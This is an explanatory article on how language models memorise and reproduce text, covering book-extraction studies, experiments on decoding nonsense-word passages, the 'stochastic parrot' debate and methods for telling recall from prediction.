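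The main test used an instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 70B that Ma and colleagues had trained further on passages from other books. Before this extra training, the model had reproduced almost nothing, even from *Alice*, but afterwards its score for *Alice* was close to the base model's. Instruction tuning had evidently changed what the model would output but left its record of the book largely intact.

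### What came out of commercial models

The same problem affects tests of commercial models, since developers add safeguards against reproducing copyrighted text. The amount that comes out is therefore only a minimum for what the weights contain. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They counted only matching stretches of at least 100 words, in the right order and with small differences allowed. These are their best results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*:

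| Model | Share of the book recovered |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% |

The longest single stretch, from Gemini 2.5 Pro, was 9,070 words. The table's figures can't be used to rank the models by how much they have stored, because the researchers used different settings for each. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, so its result doesn't show whether it could have recalled the rest.

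Ahmed and colleagues tried 13 books in all, mostly ones that Llama 3.1 70B was already known to recall well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced more than 94% of three others: *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. Most of the remaining runs recovered 10% or less. As a check, the researchers also tried a novel published in July 2025, after the four models were trained, and none of them could continue its opening.

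When a model fails to recall a passage, it may write a plausible substitute. In the opening of *A Game of Thrones*, a shadow emerges "from the dark of the wood" with "flesh pale as milk". GPT-4.1 wrote that it emerged "from the trees", with "armor pale as bone". The model then described a fight involving the right characters, but mostly in different words. It reproduced some of the scene's content but not its wording, so the researchers did not count this as extraction.

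### Sorting the passages that models reproduce

Even an exact match doesn't always come from recall. In 2024, Prashanth and colleagues tried to separate the possible causes by sorting matches into recitation (text with at least six copies in the training data), reconstruction (text that follows a template) and recollection (everything else). They ran a shorter form of the extraction test, with 32 tokens of prompt and 32 of continuation, on all the training data of the Pythia models.

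To test whether its categories were useful, "Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect" used statistical models to predict whether Pythia would memorise a given sequence, based on features such as the number of copies, the rarity of the tokens and how predictable the text was for Pythia. Three separate predictors, one for each category, were more accurate than a single predictor for all sequences, and more accurate than three predictors based on the best division an automatic search could find. The features had different effects in different categories. Rare tokens, for example, were a particular obstacle to recollection. Recitation was the most common category in every model. Recollection grew fastest with model size and made up 11.3% of memorised sequences in the largest model.

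Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025), in *Guess or Recall?*, tested whether Pythia handles each category differently inside the network, which better predictions do not establish. Each layer of a language model has a mechanism called attention, which assigns weights that control how much each token draws on the ones before it. The researchers arranged these weights in grids and trained small image-recognition networks to identify a sequence's category from its grids. If recitation and recollection worked differently, these networks should have been able to distinguish them.

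They often could not. The researchers scored each category by F1, which falls when the network misses sequences that belong to the category or wrongly assigns others to it. The worst category under the 2024 classification scored 64.7%, while a simpler scheme scored at least 89.0% for every category. The simpler scheme has three categories: "guess", for memorised sequences where the prompt largely determines at least half of the continuation; "recall", for all other memorised sequences; and a third for sequences that the model did not memorise. Sorting into three categories is easier than sorting into four, but the simpler scheme still scored clearly higher after the researchers adjusted for this. Their results suggest that a model recalls a text with a thousand copies in its training data in much the same way as one with fewer, and that repetition mainly makes recall more likely.

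The two kinds of memorised sequence differed in their attention patterns. The most distinctive patterns for "guess" sequences were in the lower layers and linked parts of the prompt directly to similar parts of the continuation. Those for "recall" sequences were in the top layers, where each token drew mainly on the few tokens just before it. This evidence is indirect, because a pattern that identifies a category doesn't necessarily produce the text.

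### Why recall depends on general language skill

A model could store memorised texts in a part of the network that plays no role in ordinary writing. To test this, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, continued training two copies of a partly trained Pythia model on the same data, but added passages from web pages newer than the original dataset to one copy's training. They repeated this with the tokens of each passage shuffled into random order.

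In most of the comparisons, the models memorised longer stretches of normal passages than of shuffled ones. A separate store that only copied tokens should handle both about equally well. Versions from later in training, which were better at predicting language in general, also memorised more than earlier ones. A likely reason is that a model that predicts English well has less to store from a normal passage than from a shuffled one, where almost every token is hard to predict.

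Seeing a passage once was not enough for the model with 6.9 billion weights to memorise it. The model could then reproduce at most about 12 consecutive tokens of a normal passage and about 5 of a shuffled one. Huang and colleagues also examined sequences that this model could reproduce even though they seemed to be very rare in its training data. About half followed a template whose variable parts were usually in the prompt, and another fifth were slight variants of other texts. The rest were regular patterns, such as numbered lists, or combinations of common phrases.

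The researchers then traced how a prompt triggers recall. For every token in a prompt, each layer of the model produces a list of numbers called a hidden state. They replaced one hidden state at a time with one from an unrelated text and checked whether the next word changed. This is how they found that "thank" in the Harry Potter opening depends on the name Dursley while "much" does not. The influence of "Dursley" came from a middle layer, where the hidden state seems to represent something like "a character from Harry Potter" rather than the exact name. This would explain why the model gave the same continuation when the prompt named the Weasleys, another family in the books. Across the memorised sequences, fewer and fewer words depended directly on the prompt as the continuation went on.

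Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, found a similar overlap in a setting where memory and general skill lead to different answers. They trained a small model on 40,000 additions of four-digit numbers and gave 5% of them random wrong answers, such as 3012 + 2473 = 7143. The model could match these only by memorising them. After about 4,000 steps, it gave the correct first digit (5 in this example) even for problems with wrong answers in the training data. It began to switch to the memorised digit (7 in this example) only after about 5,000 steps.

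The finished model still worked out the correct answer before giving the wrong one. When the researchers read off a provisional answer from each layer, the next-to-last layer gave the correct digit about 50% of the time and the memorised digit about 10% of the time. The last layer gave the memorised digit almost every time.

In a second task, the model learned facts about invented people and answered questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" To work out the answer, it first has to identify Adam's mentor, Drew, but it does not need to do this to repeat a wrong answer it has memorised. Even so, removing information about Drew from the hidden states made the memorised answer much less likely, though the effect on correct answers to new questions was larger. The researchers also mapped the circuits, the connections in the network that are enough to produce a particular behaviour.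 The circuit for answering new questions lay almost entirely within the one for memorised answers.

These models were tiny and memorised one-word answers, so the results may not carry over to a large model reciting a novel. General learning also doesn't always come first. Du and colleagues point to grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples long before it learns the underlying rule.

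Memorisation starts from a model's general skill at predicting text, but it can also damage that skill. Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, trained small models on an artificial language with 60 words and a simple grammar. A model that knew the grammar perfectly would need 20.9 bits to specify a six-word sentence, so a model that needs fewer for a training sentence must have memorised something about it. Early in training, the number of bits fell at the same rate for training sentences and new ones. Over a million training steps, the larger models went well below 20.9 bits on the training sentences, but their predictions for new sentences got worse.

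If recall relies on general language skill, a memorised text should be hard to delete. The Stanford AI Lab describes tests of three methods for making a model forget 90 memorised sequences. Afterwards, the models reproduced 10 to 15 more tokens from slightly altered or longer prompts than from the original ones. One model no longer continued Shakespeare's first sonnet correctly from its opening lines, but it completed a later part when given a few more lines. The methods also made the models worse at language in general.

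Other work suggests that the overlap is only partial. Menta, Agrawal and Agarwal (2025) switched off attention in the highest layers of a model, which reduced word-for-word recall but left general performance largely intact. Dentan and colleagues, who discuss this experiment, suggest that these layers fill in the words between the ones the model has stored. Filling in words is still a language skill, but it seems to matter more for reciting a memorised text than for writing a new one.

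## How a model decodes passages whose content words were replaced by nonsense

An extraction test gives a model an intact piece of the original text. Two papers from 2026 describe a harder task, in which the model gets a whole passage after a program has replaced nearly all its content words with nonsense. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas published a few striking examples in January, and Lupyan and Yang published a test on 150 passages in February. The best translations came very close to the original, but many gave the gist and got the details wrong.

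### Turning a sentence into nonsense

The researchers call these texts "Jabberwockified", after Lewis Carroll's 1871 poem "Jabberwocky", which begins "'Twas brillig and the slithy toves". Readers can partly follow the poem because it keeps many ordinary words and builds some of its invented ones from real ones. "Slithy", for example, combines "slimy" and "lithe". To rule out clues like this, the researchers used random strings that look more or less pronounceable in English but have no connection to the words they replace.

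In one example, a program turns "He dragged a second chair", a sentence from an unpublished text, into "He dwushed a ghanc zawk". It keeps the function words "He" and "a" and the "-ed" ending of "dragged". It also keeps the word order, punctuation, capital letters and numerals. Everything it keeps forms the skeleton of the passage. The program sometimes replaces function words too. In one text, "could" became "twaw".

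Within a passage, a word gets the same substitute every time, but the substitutes change from one passage to the next. "Phelse" stands for "seven" in a sports story and for "heat" in a post about food.

The researchers asked the model to translate the nonsense passage into standard English, and it wrote "He dragged a spare chair". Other parts of the passage suggest that a "zawk" is a chair. Earlier, a woman "ghunged up a staught zawk, and thwuiffed down", which fits pulling up a chair and sitting down. The man's zawk then goes "plonge to hers", which fits two people sitting next to each other.

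Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas explain this kind of inference with construction grammar, a theory associated with the linguist Adele Goldberg, in which people learn a language as a large stock of patterns, from fixed idioms to very general sentence shapes. One general shape is a verb followed by two objects, as in "Lisa bought Mary a book". In the chair passage, the man "whemeed her a naif of phrave", which has the same shape, so he is probably giving her something. "A naif of phrave" also has the same form as "a glass of wine" or "a piece of cake". Each pattern fits a huge number of sentences, but far fewer scenes fit all the patterns in a passage.

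### Scoring a translation

The researchers scored each translation by its embedding similarity to the original. A separate model converts both texts into long lists of numbers. The usual comparison treats each list as an arrow in space and takes the cosine of the angle between the two arrows, which is 1 if they point in the same direction.

Even unrelated passages score above zero, because two extracts from novels share a style, many common words and often a broad kind of subject. Lupyan and Yang therefore calculated a baseline of 0.43 from randomly chosen passages of the same genre. Only a score above this suggests that the model recovered something specific to the passage it was given.

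Lupyan and Yang acknowledge that the score behaves as expected below 0.3 and above 0.75 but is ambiguous in between. In that range, a translation that gets the gist right but misses many details can score about the same as one that gets the gist wrong but some details right, although the second kind is much rarer. The average for every version of their experiment falls in this range. The averages are still useful for comparing versions, but they don't show whether a typical translation got the story or the details right. Lupyan and Yang plan to measure the two separately.

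### Results for 150 passages

The passages were about 250 words long and came from fiction, podcast transcripts, and film and television scripts. The similarity between a translation and its original averaged 0.59 and ranged from 0.34 to 0.99. The average is well above the 0.43 baseline for unrelated passages, but it covers only 28% of the distance from that baseline to a perfect 1. The lowest-scoring translation was no closer to its original than an unrelated passage would normally be.

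The only passage that a model recovered completely was an excerpt from Charles Dickens's *Great Expectations*, a novel in the training data. Passages of spoken language were the hardest to decode.

Lupyan and Yang also found that the ten easiest words for the models to recover were "thank", "matter", "think", "know", "talk", "guess", "want", "tell", "speak" and "able". Verbs, adverbs and numbers were among the easiest types of word, and nouns were among the hardest. It is therefore a little surprising that spoken passages were difficult, since people often use words like "think" and "guess" in conversation. One possible explanation is that the topic of a conversation depends mostly on its nouns.

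The best predictor of whether the model recovered a word was how common that word is in English. This effect was nearly twice as strong as that of the overall quality of the model's translation of the passage, and more than four times as strong as that of the word's frequency in the passage. Part of the effect can be explained by guessing, since a model that is unsure between several candidates will tend to choose a common word, and common words are more often right.

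### Taking away more clues

Lupyan and Yang then made five other versions of the passages to see which parts of the skeleton the models depended on. The interval in the table probably contains the true average.

| Version of the passage | Average similarity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Every content word replaced by BLANK | 0.592 | 0.571–0.613 |
| Standard nonsense words | 0.589 | 0.579–0.599 |
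| No punctuation | 0.560 | 0.552–0.569 |
| No modal verbs | 0.558 | 0.549–0.567 |
| No verbs or prepositions | 0.499 | 0.489–0.509 |
| Lower case, no numerals | 0.476 | 0.466–0.487 |

Losing punctuation, which marks where clauses end and which sentences are questions or speech, lowered the average by about 0.03. Losing the modal verbs lowered it by the same amount, even though English has only about ten of them. Modals such as "must", "should" and "might" help distinguish a rule or a piece of advice from a report of something that happened.

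Without verbs and prepositions, the models lost more than half of their advantage over the baseline. Prepositions carry much of the information about how the missing things relate to each other. In the chair passage, "up", "down" and "to" made furniture a good guess.

Putting everything in lower case and removing the numerals reduced the advantage the most, by about 70%. Capital letters identify names, and numerals can identify the subject. Because Lupyan and Yang made both changes together, the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

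Surprisingly, the average didn't fall when every content word was replaced with BLANK. In the standard version, a model can use the fact that "zawk" occurs three times to look for a meaning that fits all three places. The BLANK version removes this information, which ought to matter because Lupyan and Yang found that words repeated within a passage were easier to translate, even after they allowed for how common the words are in English.

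The scores varied more with BLANK, which the average doesn't show. Some passages became impossible to recover, while others came out much better than before. BLANK was also the only change under which a model recovered any passage as fully as it had recovered the Dickens excerpt. Lupyan and Yang don't explain why BLANK works so well. A possible reason is that nonsense words can hurt as well as help. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas note that a random string makes the task harder when it happens to look like a real word, and BLANK can't mislead a model this way.

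In one passage about American law, BLANK replaces the content words of an explanation that federal law takes priority over state law. The remaining fragments include "has BLANK over any" and a sentence in which a BLANK BLANK "BLANKs with" another, after which one is BLANKed and so is the other. The wording suggests two things that conflict and a fixed outcome for each. Google's Gemini 3 Pro restored one clause exactly: "If a state law conflicts with federal law".

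In the original, the state law is then invalidated and the federal law followed. Gemini 3 Pro wrote these two outcomes in the opposite order, probably because nothing in the BLANK version marked which law was which. An older model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, kept the order when it decoded the nonsense-word version, where "strith phlaint" stood for "state law" throughout.

The original passage uses labels on hearing aids as its example, but both models wrote about cigarettes. The passage comes from the supplementary materials of a published paper, so it may have been in the training data, but Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas never saw any model mention hearing aids. They take this as a sign that the models worked out the passage rather than retrieving it. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a model can memorise only part of a text. Gemini 3 Pro also named the right state, Massachusetts, where the passage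 had only a BLANK. It could have remembered the state from the original, inferred it from knowledge of American law or guessed correctly.

### How clues combine

Lupyan and Yang tested the effect of context by giving models some of the passages in stages, adding one sentence to the text with each request. Scores rose as the text grew, and later sentences improved the translation of earlier ones. One original sentence describes "the little pasture in which the old mare was grazing". With little context, a model wrote of "the small room in which the woman was pacing". When the text contained 225 replaced content words, the model wrote of an outdoor place "where the young person was playing", and the score rose from 0.37 to 0.64.

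All the added context was also nonsense, so the improvement came from the structure of the other sentences. The example also shows that a decoding can score 0.64, above the average for the whole experiment, and still leave out the horse.

A few symbols left unchanged can identify a passage's subject. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a nonsense version of an American football story on the day the sports network ESPN posted it, so the story could not have been in the training data. The model translated "in which he dwoiseed 88 plonges for 884 spelchs" as "in which he had 88 receptions for 884 yards". The original differed only in saying "recorded" instead of "had". A reception is a caught pass, and 884 yards from 88 catches is about ten yards each, a normal rate for the sport. Once the model had identified football, it could draw on what it had learned about players' contracts.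 It translated "a stauce-weash thilm for $12 proose" as a one-year deal for $12 million, which was also right, although the original called the deal an extension.

The model got other details wrong. It wrote "Giants" for the Steelers and "Eagles" for the Dolphins, because the context showed that the names were football teams but not which ones. It also reversed the writer's opinion, turning "seven years of relative mediocrity" into "earlier seasons of steady growth". The remaining words and grammar of that phrase fit either view. The original said that the player had been underpaid on an old contract, but the model wrote that he had been put on waivers, which means his team had made him available to other teams.

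In another test, the researchers gave OpenAI's o3 a nonsense version of a recent Reddit post in which someone in the Netherlands asks whether a type of bacon is safe to eat raw. They then tried again with only one word restored, changing "Splud" back to "Netherlands".

| Detail in the post | Original | Translation of the nonsense | Translation with "Netherlands" restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | ontbijtspek, "breakfast bacon" | MSG, sold as Ajinomoto | rookvlees, "smoked beef" |
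| Where it was in the shop | near the cured sandwich meats | with the stir-fry seasonings | with the sliced sandwich meats |
| Where the writer looked for answers | in English and Dutch | on Google and Wikipedia | in English and Dutch |

Even the first translation has the right events in the right order. The writer apologises for a basic question, describes a shopping trip with a partner, tries a little of the product at home, reads the label afterwards and finds conflicting advice. The function words and sentence structure seem to have been enough to convey this sequence, but they give almost no information about what the product is.

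The place name changed how the model interpreted words throughout the post. A product whose name needs translating suggested a Dutch food, and the model read "both Frare and Nebb" as two languages and the other items on the shelf as meat. It still chose beef when the answer was pork, and it wrote a remark from Wikipedia where the original had a cooking instruction from the package.

In both the legal passage and the food post, the model replaced an unusual detail with a more familiar one. Cigarette warnings are a more obvious subject for a labelling law than hearing aid information, and MSG is a more common worry in English-language discussions than ontbijtspek. This fits the finding that common words are the easiest to restore. It also means that a fluent, believable translation is most likely to be wrong about the details that made the original distinctive.

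### Learning nonsense words by using them

Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas also used *The Gostak*, a text-based computer game from 2001, to test whether a model could learn what nonsense words mean by using them. The player types commands to explore a world and solve puzzles. The grammar is English, but most of the vocabulary is invented. The opening describes a place "where gitches frike and duscats glake".

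The game's title comes from a sentence by Andrew Ingraham, a schoolmaster who wrote about language around 1900: "The gostak distims the doshes." A reader can tell that doshes are things one can count and that a gostak can distim them. A player can also try things out in the game and learn from the response.

The researchers had a model describe its situation, write down its thoughts and issue a command, which their program passed to the game. The model first tried to "inspect" some objects called glauds and then to "look" at them. Both times the game displayed the message "That's not a dape I recognise." When the model tried "vorl glauds", the game displayed a question about which of five glauds it meant, so "vorl" was evidently a valid command.

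After ten minutes of play, the model defined "dape" as a valid command, which is clearly right. Many of its other definitions were vague. It described "frike" as an action related to interaction with gitches, which adds little to the game's opening line. It took "kirf" for a movement action, while the researchers suggest it may be a direction. The evidence seems to support no more than their conclusion that the model was starting to converge on roughly correct meanings.

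Players have published dictionaries for the game, and these may have been in the model's training data. But models without web access could not translate any of the game's words unless they had played it first, so the definitions seem to have come mainly from playing.

### What is known about the mechanism

Lupyan and Yang write that they have "only the vaguest outlines of the mechanism". They don't know whether a model first identifies the genre and topic and then uses them to choose individual words, or starts from small grammatical patterns and works up to the topic. Restoring one place name in the food post changed many of the model's other word choices, which is evidence that information about the topic can influence them. It doesn't explain how a model finds the topic without a place name.

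*Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models* (2025) found that different neurons mattered when models judged sentences that follow hierarchical rules, which apply to phrases nested inside other phrases, and sentences that follow linear rules, which depend on the position of words in a string. To check that the neurons for hierarchical grammar were not just responding to familiar English, the researchers repeated the test with nonsense words. The neurons that mattered were, to a significant extent, the same. Models therefore seem to process the grammar of a nonsense sentence with some of the same machinery they use for ordinary English. This would help explain how they follow the grammar of a nonsense passage, but not how they work out that it refers to a chair or a football team.

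Researchers have often used nonsense words to try to remove meaning from text. *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (2021) filled English sentences with invented words from the ARC Nonword Database, a collection of 358,534 made-up syllables, to separate a model's representation of grammar from its representation of meaning. The assumption that nonsense words remove meaning still seems reasonable for single sentences, since "He dwushed a ghanc zawk" is too ambiguous to decode on its own. The 2026 results suggest that the assumption becomes less safe as the text gets longer.

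People are much worse at the task, but they can do some of it. A research assistant who read the nonsense version of the legal passage said it felt like the Code of Hammurabi, an ancient set of laws. Lupyan and Yang describe an earlier experiment in which adults read a 600-word children's story full of nonsense words. Afterwards, 38% correctly chose "an insect" as the meaning of "stronk", which had replaced "cricket". None of the people who answered without reading the story chose it. Choosing from a list is far easier than translating a passage, so this is only limited evidence that people and models use the same process.

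It is also unclear whether models have an advantage because they have learned patterns that people never learn or because they make better use of the same ones. All the tests were in English, and Lupyan and Yang suggest that nonsense-word texts may be easier to decode in languages where word endings carry more grammatical information.

### Parrots, databases and blurry pictures

Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas present their results as evidence against several popular descriptions of language models. One comes from the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, who compared the models to a database, with Wikipedia "mashed together with statistics". His description fits one of their own tests quite well. When they replaced nearly every word in the first verse of "Jabberwocky" with BLANK, models still identified the poem from lines like "All BLANK were the BLANK". The poem is famous, so the models had almost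 certainly stored it and could match the remaining words to it.

The football story and the food post are different because the models had no stored copy of either. The models must still have used memorised facts, including facts about player contracts and Dutch food. But looking up a fact requires knowing which fact to look for, and the passages contained hardly any real words to search with.

The writer Ted Chiang called ChatGPT "a blurry JPEG of the web", after the image format that saves space by discarding fine detail. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas reply that models have learned patterns that allow them to "deblur" a text, much as a reader recognises a smudged word from the sentence around it. The comparison works for the chair sentence but less well for the food post, where the model produced a detailed description of somebody worrying about MSG. Models can fill in missing detail, but that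 detail may be wrong.

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) described a language model as a "stochastic parrot", a system that strings words together by probability without reference to meaning. Lupyan and Yang argue that such a parrot should be unable to translate a nonsense version of *Great Expectations*, whether or not the novel was in its training data. The prompt contains almost none of the book's distinctive words, so the model has no familiar string to continue.

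Eryk Salvaggio disagreed in *Unreasonable Effectiveness*, a Cybernetic Forests blog post written the week the January paper came out. He argues that people who attack the "stochastic parrot" metaphor focus on "parrot" and forget "stochastic". In his view, a model fills blanks with statistically likely words, and nothing in the experiments requires it to think. The post also quotes an earlier argument by Bender and a co-author that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning. They already accept that models learn form, so a model that uses form well does not contradict their argument.

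*Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes a co-author of the parrots paper who makes a similar point. The co-author says that models "are not designed for verbatim playback of text" and that they parrot smaller spans that are probable in context. If that is what the metaphor means, producing a text that was never in the training data does not refute it.

The LessWrong post separates seven claims that people make under the "stochastic parrot" label. The nonsense-word results count against one of them, that models only appear competent because of brittle pattern-matching, since the models coped with this strange input without special training. The results are much weaker evidence about whether a model understands anything. The similarity score measures how close the translation is to the original, and a model could score well with or without understanding. Lupyan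 and Agüera y Arcas describe the process as pattern-matching, and differ from Salvaggio mainly in holding that human thought works in much the same way.

Salvaggio also argues that the prompt, which a person wrote, supplies the structure and therefore the meaning, while the model only transforms it. The experiments partly support this, since translations got worse as Lupyan and Yang removed more of the skeleton. But the model had to supply the fact that Dutch shops sell smoked beef with the sandwich meats, because it wasn't in the prompt for the food post.

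*Large language models are not about natural language* (2025), which predates both papers, objects more broadly that models can teach us little about language because they analyse "flattened" strings of words by probability, whereas the human mind builds nested structures. The neurons that respond to hierarchical grammar, even in nonsense sentences, are evidence that models do more than track strings. Lupyan and Yang go further, suggesting that efficient language processing in both people and machines probably depends on closely integrating grammar, word meanings and general knowledge. Their results support this more strongly for models than for people, who mostly can't do the task.

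In October, Salvaggio (2026) published a close reading of the original parrots paper and called the metaphor "increasingly contested". But Salvaggio's January post grants that the experiments raise a good question, which is how different arrangements of blanks come to suggest different meanings. Downes (2026), commenting on that post, suggests that models are finding signs of meaning that people probably use without knowing it.

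## How to tell recall from prediction

When Gemini 3 Pro filled a blank in the passage about American law with "Massachusetts", nobody could establish whether it had remembered the state or worked it out. To tell, a researcher needs to know how well the same model would have done if the passage had never been in its training data. The most direct way to find out is to train another model without the passage. Few people can afford to do this with a large model, so most researchers make less reliable estimates from other texts or from words that seem impossible to guess.

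### Why a match needs a baseline

Suppose a model gives each of the next 50 tokens of a text a probability of 0.4, which is high for prose it has not stored. Its chance of writing all 50 correctly is 0.4⁵⁰, or about 10⁻²⁰. If it gives each token 0.98 instead, the chance is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 0.36.

A probability of 0.36 would be very strong evidence of recall for a page of a novel, but no evidence for a times table, because a model that has learned to multiply can predict almost every token of a table it has never seen. A researcher therefore has to compare the probability with what the model achieves on similar texts that it did not train on. This comparison is harder for short matches, because the two chances differ by a factor of only about 8,000 over 10 tokens, compared with about 3 × 10¹⁹ over 50 tokens.

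In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, published in July 2026, Cooper and colleagues use a deliberately bad test to show the need for a baseline. They gave an instruction-tuned version of OLMo 2 32B the first 50 tokens of 3,000 Wikipedia articles from its training data and asked it to repeat them. The model only had to copy the prompt, so a high score was not evidence of memorisation. It repeated 70.1% of these openings exactly, and 70.6% of the openings from 3,000 articles newer than its training data.

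Cooper and colleagues found a similar problem in a method that other researchers had seriously proposed. A program searches for a prompt that makes the model write a target text, and the text counts as memorised if the prompt is shorter. Using a slightly modified version of this method, they got Llama 2 13B to produce the hockey player Wayne Gretzky's 17-token line "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take" from a 14-token prompt, and a 23-token remark by the basketball player Jalen Brunson from a 22-token prompt. Brunson made his remark during the 2026 NBA Finals, long after the model was trained, and the prompt contained several words from the remark. The model may well have memorised Gretzky's line, but passing this test doesn't establish that it did.

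### Training with and without the text

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, gave a formula for comparing models trained with and without a text. The counterfactual memorisation of a text x is

mem(x) = average score on x of models trained with x − average score on x of models trained without x.

A model's score on a text is the share of tokens it predicts correctly when given the real text before each one. In an invented example, three models trained with a news article score 0.86, 0.88 and 0.90 on it, and three trained without it score 0.31, 0.33 and 0.35. The averages are 0.88 and 0.33, and the difference, 0.55, is the article's counterfactual memorisation. A weather report that follows a template might average 0.93 with and 0.90 without, a difference of only 0.03. The models predict the weather report better than the article,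 but training on it barely improved their predictions.

Zhang and colleagues trained 400 small models, each on a random quarter of about two million documents. Any one document was therefore in the training data of roughly 100 models and missing from roughly 300. The researchers could compare these two groups for every document without training new models for each one, which would be impractical with millions of documents.

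One of the three collections tested was made up of news articles. In it, an announcement of new share options, which differed from many others only in details like the company and the price, scored 0.04. A report about a Texas school that had suspended a student scored 0.28, and an announcement printed entirely in capital letters scored 0.65. Very difficult texts, such as badly formatted pages, scored low because even the models trained on them couldn't predict them well. The models went through their data 60 times, far more than is usual for a large model, so these scores probably exaggerate how much a large model would retain from a single document.

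A low score also doesn't prove that a model can work out the text from general patterns. If a researcher removed one copy of "I Have a Dream" from a large collection, the model would still learn the words from the many remaining copies. The speech would score close to zero even if every model could recite it, because the formula measures the effect of only one document. To test whether a model needs to have seen the wording at all, a researcher would have to remove every copy.

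Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, avoided much of this problem by adding texts instead of removing them. They trained pairs of models with one or eight billion weights. Both models in a pair had the same training data, except that one also received book passages, biographies and test questions. The researchers first deleted 7,540 documents that matched any of these texts, then inserted each text 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, choosing the number at random. The texts inserted zero times make unusually good controls, because only chance separates them from the others. The method works only for models that researchers train themselves, so it can't show what an existing commercial model has memorised.

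### A cheaper substitute for retraining

Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026) had to train 50 extra models to calculate counterfactual memorisation for just 50 phrases. Their paper, *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, proposes a substitute that needs only the finished model. It divides the probability the model gives an ending after its own opening by the average probability it gives the same ending after openings picked at random from the training data.

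In the researchers' example, a model might complete the prompt "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe". The name may be likely because it is a common placeholder, even if this exact sentence was in the training data. If an ending is also fairly likely after unrelated openings, the ratio is low and they don't count the sequence as memorised. Across the 50 phrases, the ratio had a correlation of 0.71 with counterfactual memorisation.

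Tiwari and colleagues then applied their test to sequences that the usual extraction test would count as memorised by the largest Llama and OPT models they used. Between 55% and 90% of these sequences failed the new test. About 40% of the sequences in a set from an extraction competition also failed it, although each of those occurred only once in the training data.

An ending can be likely after many openings because the model has stored it from thousands of copies, as with the standard wording of a software licence. We therefore can't conclude that models produced most of these sequences by generalising. The test is good at finding cases where a model links one particular opening to one particular ending, but it is less useful for separating generalisation from recall of very common text.

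### Deleting memorised text and training again

Liu and colleagues tried to remove the wording by deleting memorised sequences from the training data and retraining. When they deleted only exact matches, the new models still completed around 40% of the deleted sequences. The share was similar at every model size they tried, from 350 million to 2.8 billion weights.

The main cause seems to be near-duplicates. One surviving sequence was the opening of the Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution. The researchers had deleted only passages that matched all 50 tokens, so they missed one copy with "state" in lowercase and another that skipped a few words. A second surviving sequence was an advertisement for an essay-writing service, which appeared repeatedly with different essay titles.

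The researchers then applied a stricter rule, removing every passage that shared 20 consecutive tokens with a target, but shorter overlaps remained. The new model could still complete a word-game website's entry for "amp". Its training data contained the entries for "locum" and "dona", which use the same sentences with a different word and different letters, so the model could recall the template and take the details from the prompt.

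Many of the 1% that survived even the five-token filter were lists that follow an obvious order, such as the alphabet or the ten times table. A few also required facts. Given the start of a list of American presidents and their terms, the model continued with Thomas Jefferson (1801–1809) and James Madison. It had presumably learned the dates from texts with a different layout.

Liu and colleagues checked whether stricter deletion had left more predictable sequences by testing two models trained on other data. They also had Gemini 1.5 Pro judge whether each sequence simply continued a pattern. All three checks supported this explanation. The researchers found no case of "creative generalization", their term for a model reproducing a text that neither follows a pattern nor resembles anything in its training data.

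The strictest deletion also removed about 31% of the training data, compared with 0.05% for exact matches. The new model therefore had less text of every kind to learn from, which may explain a little of the drop from 40% to 1%. In general, when researchers try to train a model without a particular text, a loose filter leaves near-copies behind, but a very strict one also removes ordinary phrases and facts that the model could have used to generalise.

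### Teaching a text through damaged copies

Liu and colleagues then tried the reverse experiment, teaching a model a text without showing it any long stretch of the original. They used three main texts, each about 1,000 characters long and too recent to be in the models' training data: part of a *New York Times* article about the sprinter Noah Lyles, a tweet about tokenisation and part of a Google blog post about a quantum chip. They made 2,000 damaged copies of each text and used these to train models with half a billion to nine billion weights.

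They damaged the copies in several ways:

- **Chunks.** Each copy keeps one short stretch of the text and fills the rest with random tokens.
- **Dropped tokens.** Random tokens replace some of the originals, either at regular intervals or by chance.
- **Flipped capitals.** Letters switch at random between capital and small, as in "CHalleNges". A reader can still recognise the word, but software cuts it into completely different tokens.

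Chunks worked badly, and the models mostly failed to complete the text when the chunks were 25 tokens long. Even the smallest model completed the tweet word for word with dropped tokens, when each token had a 50% chance of being replaced. Flipping capitals was also generally effective. Larger models usually did better than smaller ones, and in some cases the models needed only a few training steps.

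A search for long shared sequences would miss most of these copies, but together they contain the whole text. If random tokens replace half of the original tokens in each of 2,000 copies, the right token still appears at each position in about 1,000 of them, while any particular wrong token hardly ever does. A simple program could restore the text by taking the most common token at each position. At the rate that Shilov and colleagues measured for copies with half their tokens replaced, 2,000 damaged copies would contribute as much to memorisation as at least 260 exact ones.

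The models were therefore recalling a particular text that they had learned in an unusual way. The experiment is mainly a warning that n-gram searches can miss this kind of training. A dishonest developer could train a model on the answers to a test and truthfully report that the training data shared no long sequences with the test. Liu and colleagues needed the original text to make the damaged copies, and they failed to produce the same effect with natural data.

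### Comparing with matched controls

Without retraining a model, a researcher can compare its results on texts from its training data with its results on matched controls, which are excluded texts chosen to be as similar as possible. The controls provide an estimate of how accurate prediction alone can be. For an artificial language like the one Wang and colleagues used, a researcher can calculate this limit exactly. Nobody knows the limit for English, so researchers have to rely on the estimate from controls.

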